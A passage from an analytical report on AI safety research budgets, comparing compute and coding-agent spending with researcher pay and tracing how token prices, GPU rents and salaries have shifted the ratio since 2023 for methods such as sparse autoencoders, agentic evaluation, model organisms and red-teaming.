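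Government accounts can have the same gap. If a public laboratory runs its experiments on a national supercomputer, another department may pay for the machine, and the laboratory's accounts may show no charge. An allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours would be worth $125,000 at the reference rate, which is the cost of five researcher-months.

Leaving out credits can make an organisation's compute-to-staff ratio look several times lower than it is. Suppose a nonprofit employs ten researchers at the reference rate, for $3 million a year. It spends $60,000 on API calls and receives another $240,000 in credits. The ratio calculated from its accounts is 0.02, but with the credits included it is 0.10.

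The $240,000 is the right estimate of what the work would cost someone else. It may overstate what the credits are worth to the nonprofit, which might have bought only $100,000 worth of tokens with its own money. Credits usually work with one company's models and may expire before a team is ready to use them, so most managers would prefer the same sum in cash. A funder deciding whether to replace expired credits should therefore ask which experiments the team would still pay for.

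A frontier lab's accounts are no easier to use, because most of its compute serves customers. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on running its models between August and December 2025, and $1 billion on staff. The ratio of compute to staff spending is 4 to 1, but the $4 billion includes the cost of serving paying and free users.

### OpenAI's figures for coding agents

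Coding agents cost money whichever method a researcher uses. OpenAI has published two sets of figures on its research staff's use of them, valued at the prices an outside customer would pay.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day by mid-August, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In November, a second OpenAI report put the October median at $2,400 and the 90th percentile at about $23,000, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

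Willison (2026) describes a chart in the September report on which the median daily figure stays near zero until February, then reaches about $50 by April and $150 by June. The table converts the daily figures to yearly ones at 250 working days and compares them with the reference researcher's cost of $300,000 a year.

| Period in 2026 | Median per day | Median per year | Share of a reference researcher | 90th percentile per day |
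|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | About $50 | $12,500 | 0.04 | |
| June | About $150 | $37,500 | 0.13 | |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | $150,000 | 0.5 | Over $7,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $600,000 | 2.0 | About $23,000 |

Much of the summer's increase came within a few weeks. dev.ua, citing Business Insider, gives a July median of $162, so the figure almost quadrupled by mid-August. Willison guesses that researchers had gained access to a new model. A more expensive model would raise spending even if researchers used the same number of tokens, so dollars may exaggerate the growth in work done. But token counts also rose steeply. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median token use in the research department was 56 times higher in June than in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in legal.

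In early October, Emberson analysed the dollar series for the research group Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Emberson fitted curves with a breakpoint, a date at which the growth rate can change, and found that spending had recently been doubling about once a month. The October median, which OpenAI published later, fits this well, because the median had doubled twice in about two months, from $600 to $2,400.

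For a budget, the average matters more than the median, because an employer pays for the heaviest users too. The published percentiles are enough to calculate a minimum. In mid-August, a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths used at least $600. Even if the other half used nothing, the average was at least:

- 0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940 a day

The same calculation for October gives at least $3,260 a day, or $815,000 a year. That is 2.7 times the cost of the reference researcher.

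### Comparing the agents with their users' pay

The October median for agent use comes to $50,000 a month. Without equity, an OpenAI researcher paid the midpoint of the advertised range costs about $44,200 a month, so the agents cost slightly more than the person using them. If OpenAI's staff cost as much as Anthropic's do with equity, $115,700 a month, the agents cost 0.43 times as much as the researcher.

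OpenAI also pays less than list price for its own tokens. Epoch AI estimates that running models cost OpenAI $4 billion against $6 billion of revenue, or 67 cents per dollar of sales. At that rate, tokens with a list price of $2,400 would cost OpenAI $1,600, and the monthly total would be $33,000. The true cost may be lower, since the $4 billion includes serving free users. But when chips are scarce, the list price better reflects what OpenAI gives up by using the tokens itself.

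According to The Rundown AI, 101 staff answered a survey in the November report, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in return for three months of access to frontier agents. A team of ten that gave up four people for those three months would save $300,000 in staff costs at the reference rate, but agents for the remaining six would cost $900,000 at the October median. The trade saves money only if a researcher costs more than $75,000 a month. That could well be true at a frontier lab that pays in equity, but not at any of the nonprofits or universities whose costs appear earlier.

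The 40% is a rough figure because the question was hypothetical, and the people answering it didn't actually have to give up four colleagues. Researchers also have little reason to economise on tokens that their employer provides, so some of the $2,400 probably goes on attempts that nobody would make if the money came out of a project's grant.

### Heavy use and useful work

High spending on agents shows that they are being run, but they often fail. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had at least doubled since March, though researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. OpenAI says in the September report that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six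 months.

Running time is just as hard to interpret. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 per human workday in mid-August. Some of that time came from several agents working at once on parts of one problem. OpenAI's interviewees complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

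The figures also cover more than safety research. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and the September report has no separate figure for safety teams. Safety staff may use the same agents as heavily as their colleagues do, but someone who mainly reads transcripts or designs threat models has fewer tasks to give an agent than someone who maintains training code.

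In one respect the figures are too low, because they leave out some agent use and the experiments that agents start. In August, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its chip supply had also grown, so agents may explain only part of the increase. Still, a team that buys more agent time will probably see its GPU bill rise too.

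### What a team paying retail might spend

Mink, writing for The Rundown AI, argues that large budgets for running models may give frontier labs a competitive advantage. A small nonprofit paying list price would have to triple what it spends on each researcher to match OpenAI's October median, but it can get a lot of use out of agents for much less.

The 56-minute neuroscience run described earlier cost $10.23 in tokens at Fable 5.2's prices, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, an agent would cost $88 for eight hours. OpenAI's agents seem to cost far more. Dividing the minimum October average of $3,260 by 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays gives at least $71 an hour. OpenAI's staff may use more expensive models or keep less of the input in the cache.

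Two agents running all day would cost an outside researcher $175 a day, or $44,000 a year. Two is realistic for careful work, judging by the MATS fellow who could not keep track of four. PBT-Bench, the middle case for agentic evaluation, had a ratio of 0.036 without the researcher's own agents, and the table adds several levels of agent use to it.

| Agent use by each researcher | Per working day | Per month | PBT-Bench's ratio |
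|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 0.04 |
| One agent all day | $88 | $1,800 | 0.11 |
| Two agents all day | $175 | $3,700 | 0.18 |
| OpenAI's median, mid-August | $600 | $12,500 | 0.54 |
| MATS technical allowance, all spent on agents | $768 | $16,000 | 0.68 |
| OpenAI's median, October | $2,400 | $50,000 | 2.04 |

Even with only two agents per researcher, the agents cost four times as much as the rest of the project's compute. At OpenAI's October median, the benchmark's own runs, pilots and discarded versions would make up less than 2% of the compute bill. When experiments are cheap, how much researchers use agents therefore affects the budget far more than the choice of method.

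Agents could also lower staff costs, the ratio's denominator, by shortening the project. If two agents per researcher cut PBT-Bench from nine researcher-months to seven, the team would save $50,000 in staff costs and spend $26,000 on agents. The ratio would rise to 0.19, but the project would cost less overall.

The fellowship allowances leave less for experiments once spending on agents is included. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public APIs, so much of their work can be priced at retail rates. Their allowance of $15,000 a month is $720 per working day, which is slightly more than OpenAI's August median and less than a third of its October median. A fellow who spent $175 a day on agents would have about $11,400 a month left for experiments. With the summer MATS allowance of $4,000 a month, the same spending would leave about $350.

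### Whether donors should pay for large compute budgets

In effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, donors and researchers disagree about how much compute to fund. Critics point out that $5,000 or $10,000 for an experiment is comparable to the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities. They think organisations usually scrutinise a hire before advertising the job but may run an experiment without any scrutiny, and that few experiments come with a clear explanation of how the result would reduce the risk from AI.

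People usually reply that these sums are small compared with salaries, and for ordinary projects they are. At the reference rate, $10,000 buys about eight working days of a researcher's time, so if a project is worth several months of that time, another $10,000 is unlikely to make it a bad use of money. Compute was 3.5% of PBT-Bench's total cost, and the benchmark could not have been produced without it.

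The reply is much weaker for the largest budgets. Critics have also heard of compute spending that would use up a high yearly salary within a month, or even days. This is possible at OpenAI's rates of use. Someone at the 90th percentile in August would spend the reference researcher's yearly cost of $300,000 in 43 working days, and someone at the 90th percentile in October would spend it in 13. A donor asked to support spending like this has good reason to examine it as closely as a hire, because it involves as much money.

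If a second researcher spends an hour reviewing the plan for a $10,000 experiment, the review costs $165, so it pays for itself if one such review in 60 stops a worthless experiment. For a $100 experiment, the review would cost more than the compute, so it would make sense to require approval only above some threshold, such as $5,800, the cost of a week of staff time. Agent spending needs a different check, perhaps a monthly limit per person, because it builds up through thousands of small requests that nobody would review one by one.

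Other sceptics object to the experiments themselves. They argue that AI companies already run plenty of them, and that experiments on today's models can't address a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly grow far beyond the range in which its good behaviour was tested. If they are right about the sharp left turn, cutting the compute budget would save only a small part of the wasted money, since most of the money in such projects goes to salaries. Their point about AI companies is more relevant to compute, because a lab can run a large experiment on its own models at internal cost, while a donor would pay list price for the same tokens. Donated money therefore achieves more when it funds work that the labs are unlikely to do.

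## How the ratio has moved since 2023

Repeating a 2023 experiment costs less today, relative to a researcher's pay, than it did then. The compute for a small sparse autoencoder, for example, costs about 30% less by this measure. But researchers now run much larger experiments. Testing one model on one agent benchmark costs six to ten times as much as a typical test did in 2022.

Three things determine the ratio: how much compute each researcher uses, its price, and the researcher's full cost.

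- Ratio = quantity of compute × price ÷ pay
- Change in ratio = change in quantity × change in price ÷ change in pay

If a team uses ten times as much compute at half the price and pay rises by 30%, the ratio becomes 10 × 0.5 ÷ 1.3, or 3.8 times what it was.

### H100 rents

In the first half of 2023, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3.05 an hour, the midpoint of the range in SemiAnalysis' price history. The price fell to $1.70 by October 2025, then rose to $2.40 by April 2026.

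| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–$3.40 | |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–$3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–$2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–$1.95 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–$2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–$2.70 | |

The composite index combines short rentals with contracts and gives the largest cloud providers more weight. It fell by more than half, while the contract price in April was only a fifth lower than in early 2023. A team's savings therefore depend on where it was renting in 2023.

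SemiAnalysis attributes the 2026 rise mainly to demand from coding agents, open models, and image and video generation. Memory chips also became much more expensive, which raised the price of servers and led some operators to delay new clusters. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

Rents rose further in the autumn, though the reported increases vary. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports an H100 rental price of $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month before. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for some Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October, its second increase in three months (KSL, *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*). But EconoTimes reports a price of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October, only 4.6% higher than a month earlier.

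Nvidia's finance chief said in November that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). That figure is a maximum, and Nvidia benefits when its old chips hold their value. The rise may be ending, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply late in the year.

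The comparisons below use $3.05 for 2023 and $2.74 for late 2026, a fall of 10%.

### Token prices

Tokens from the best available model have become moderately cheaper since 2023, and tokens from a model as good as 2023's best have become hundreds of times cheaper. The table gives list prices per million tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash outperforms the original GPT-4 on most standard tests.

| Model | Year | Input | Output |
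|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, the leading model of its time | 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model | 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model | 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model | 2025 | $0.10 | $0.40 |

The cost of running agents has fallen by more than list prices have, because providers now discount cached input. At GPT-4's prices, the 12-million-token run described earlier would have cost $362, compared with $10.23 on Fable 5.2, though no model in 2023 could have done the work. With the price this much lower and pay up 30%, a team would need to use 46 times as many tokens to keep its ratio the same.

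Open models can lower the price further. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found in September 2026 that the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of what a closed model of similar ability cost.

Token prices can fall while chip rents rise because each chip now does more work. In the year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of computing.

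Spending can rise even when prices fall. The average price paid per token fell by 39% between October and November 2026, but customers used 79% more tokens and spent 8% more, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Some of the price drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no list price changes.

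### Researchers' pay

The midpoint of the pay range in METR's job adverts rose 32% in about two years, from $300,000 in 2024 to $350,000 in December 2025 and $394,500 in August 2026. The adverts were for different jobs, so this is a rough measure of how pay has changed.

At the same pace, safety researchers' pay would have risen by about 50% since 2023, compared with 12% if it had grown by 4% a year. The estimates below assume a 30% rise, so the reference rate of $25,000 a month is equivalent to $19,200 in 2023.

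Pay has probably risen faster at frontier labs because of equity. At Anthropic, stock now costs nearly twice as much as all other pay and benefits combined. If the full cost of a lab's researchers doubled and its compute spending stayed the same, its ratio would halve.

### The same experiment at 2023 and 2026 prices

The small sparse autoencoder described earlier takes 12.4 H100-hours, which cost $38 in 2023 and $34 now. This assumes the same chip and equally efficient software in both years.

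The small model organism project, with three seeds and a control, has fallen in price by more because most of its cost is tokens for writing and judging text. It would have cost $850 with GPT-4 doing that work at 2023 prices, and it costs $418 with Fable 5.2. With a current model of roughly GPT-4's ability, the tokens would cost $4 and the whole project, including GPU time, would cost $69.

MMLU is a static benchmark, meaning a test made up of single questions, and has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. If each prompt takes 700 tokens and the model replies with one letter, a full run cost $295 with GPT-4 and costs $79 with Fable 5.2. But if Fable 5.2 writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the run costs $638.

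| Experiment | 2023 | Late 2026 | Ratio now ÷ ratio in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sparse autoencoder | $38 | $34 | 0.69 |
| Small model organism, best model of the year | $850 | $418 | 0.38 |
| Small model organism, model of GPT-4's ability | $850 | $69 | 0.06 |
| MMLU, best model, answers only | $295 | $79 | 0.21 |
| MMLU, best model, with reasoning | $295 | $638 | 1.7 |
| MMLU, model of GPT-4's ability, answers only | $295 | $1 | 0.003 |

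Better methods have cut some costs further. Hugging Face describes a way to estimate a model's MMLU score from 100 well-chosen questions, with an error of about 2%. Running those questions on Fable 5.2 with one-letter answers costs 56 cents.

Researchers who run an open model on rented chips benefit less from falling token prices. IBM reported in 2023 that testing one of its 13-billion-parameter models on HELM, a large static benchmark suite, could take 1,000 GPU-hours. At H100 rental rates, those hours would have cost $3,050 in 2023 and would cost $2,740 now. Running a hundredth of the questions usually preserves the ranking of models and would cut the current cost to $27.

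### The experiments researchers ran in each year

Stanford University released HELM in 2022, after testing 30 models on 42 sets of tasks. API fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model, and the open models took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours each. The total was roughly $100,000, or $79 per model for each set of tasks.

The equivalent figure was $494 for HAL, the agent leaderboard described earlier, and $769 for the newer models in *EarlyEval*. Testing one model on one benchmark therefore costs six to ten times as much as it did in 2022, or five to seven times as much after adjusting for researchers' pay. A full run of PaperBench, which has only 20 tasks, costs about $9,500, almost as much as running HELM's most expensive model on all 42 sets.

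Although each test now costs more, a whole project may not, because teams can run fewer tests. HAL cost $40,000, less than half as much as HELM. If HELM's 50 authors each spent an average of one month on it, at the 2023 rate, its compute-to-staff cost ratio was about 0.10, compared with 0.05 for HAL on the same assumption about authors' time.

The compute cost of the largest sparse autoencoder projects rose quickly and then stopped rising. In October 2023, Anthropic published a study of a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The study's widest autoencoder, with 131,072 features, would cost $11 to train at the reference rate, according to the training formula given earlier. Less than a year later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which took about $110,000 worth of compute, 10,000 times as much. Its successor in 2025 took perhaps $83,000 worth.

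Model-organism projects now involve more models. Anthropic's 2025 auditing study centred on one, AuditBench has 56, and Domingues and colleagues trained 104. The main change in red-teaming is that machines now do much of the searching. In 2022, Anthropic published a dataset of 38,961 attacks that paid crowdworkers had written by hand, so most of the cost was probably labour. In 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues spent $204,000 on automated audits.

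The two comparisons give opposite results because evaluators replace benchmarks that every leading model passes with harder ones, whose tasks take more steps. Lower prices also let researchers run experiments that were previously too expensive, such as testing whether a result holds across 100 model organisms. If the amount of compute used grows faster than its price falls relative to pay, the ratio rises even though each operation is cheaper.

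### Whether agents are becoming more expensive

The future cost of agentic evaluations depends partly on whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. In December 2025, Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that they may be. He used METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage.

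Ord took the costs from a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending on tokens. At their most efficient points, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply as models approached their limits, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord calls moderate evidence of an exponential rise.

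A 2026 analysis of METR's records of individual tasks found no such rise in cost relative to a person as models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours. The analysis was limited to tasks that each model had completed and that were close to its time horizon in length. On these tasks, the tokens used by recent leading models cost about 3% as much as a person doing the same work.

The two methods give very different costs for the same model. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range, because its horizon also depends on successes at much longer tasks. Ord's method therefore divides the cost of a long task by the length of a shorter one. The later analysis estimates that this overstates the typical hourly cost of a success by a factor of 9 to 64.

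The 3% figure is biased in the other direction, since agents may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR describes correcting for this by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance of success. If failures cost as much as successes, an agent that succeeds half the time costs 6% as much as a person for each completed task. In the later analysis, including failures raised the costs of some reasoning models but did not produce an upward trend.

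The levels differ because Ord's figure is close to the spending limit an evaluator has to set to see a model's full ability, while the 3% figure is the typical cost of a success. The two analyses do disagree about the trend, and the later one has better evidence because it covers more models, including newer ones. Ord's upward trend also relies heavily on o3 and GPT-5, and Ord acknowledges that METR had estimated their costs from the prices of an older, more expensive model.

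Even if tokens kept costing 3% as much as a person's time, evaluations of the best models would become more expensive because the tasks are getting longer. At METR's assumed $150 an hour for a person, a two-hour task costs $9 in tokens and a 16-hour task costs $72. According to the later analysis, horizons have recently doubled about every three months, so the cost of a task at the limit of a model's ability would grow about 16-fold in a year. METR quotes a similar conclusion from Gundlach and colleagues, that a fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper but "achieving frontier performance continues to demand higher frontier expenditure".

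The compute-to-staff ratio may also rise, depending on how evaluators measure task length. If they pay a person to complete each task, staff costs grow in step with token costs, since the human baseline for the 16-hour task costs $2,400. If they estimate the length instead, the ratio rises because token costs grow while staff costs mostly don't.

When asked about safety evaluations, Ord called the METR data weak evidence of a noisy trend. He still thought the useful compute for these evaluations was probably growing faster each year than organisations could sustainably add staff. This seems plausible, because the world's capacity to run agents is growing 4.6-fold a year and few safety teams could expand that fast. But a team's own compute grows at that rate only if its funders pay for it.

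### Which way each method has moved

| Method | Ratio for the same experiment | Ratio for the work researchers now do | Confidence in the last column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Down about 30% | Up since 2023, level or down since 2024 | Moderate |
| Agentic evaluation | Down sharply | Up per test, unclear per project | High per test, low per project |
| Model organisms | Down 60% to 95% | Probably up for large comparisons, down for single organisms | Low |
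| Red-teaming | Down about 70% for human testers | Up where machines have replaced people | High for the direction, low for the size |

The ratio of compute cost to researcher cost for a fixed sparse autoencoder would not have fallen if H100 rents had risen to $3.97 an hour, close to the median posted on-demand rate in November. The fall therefore holds reliably only for teams that pay contract or transaction prices. The fall since 2024 applies only to researchers who download a finished suite.

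For model organisms, the same-experiment estimate is more reliable than the estimate for current work. Token prices have fallen so far that no plausible error in estimated researcher pay would reverse the result. The estimate for current work depends on the number of organisms per project, which comes from a few prominent studies, and ordinary projects may have grown much less.

In 2023, an hour of human red-teaming would have used $4.20 worth of GPT-4 tokens, about 3% of what the hour cost, compared with 1% now. Automation raises the ratio by much more than this drop, from 1.1% for hired testers to 59% for the study of realistic audits. A typical team that switched to automated testing probably saw a smaller rise than that.

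Coding agents raise the ratio for all four methods. In 2023, a researcher might have paid $20 a month for an AI assistant, or 0.1% of the full cost of their time. Two agents running all day now cost 15% of it, which is more than the whole ratio in any of the middle cases. For a researcher who uses agents this heavily, the overall ratio has almost certainly risen since 2023, even if their experiments have become cheaper.
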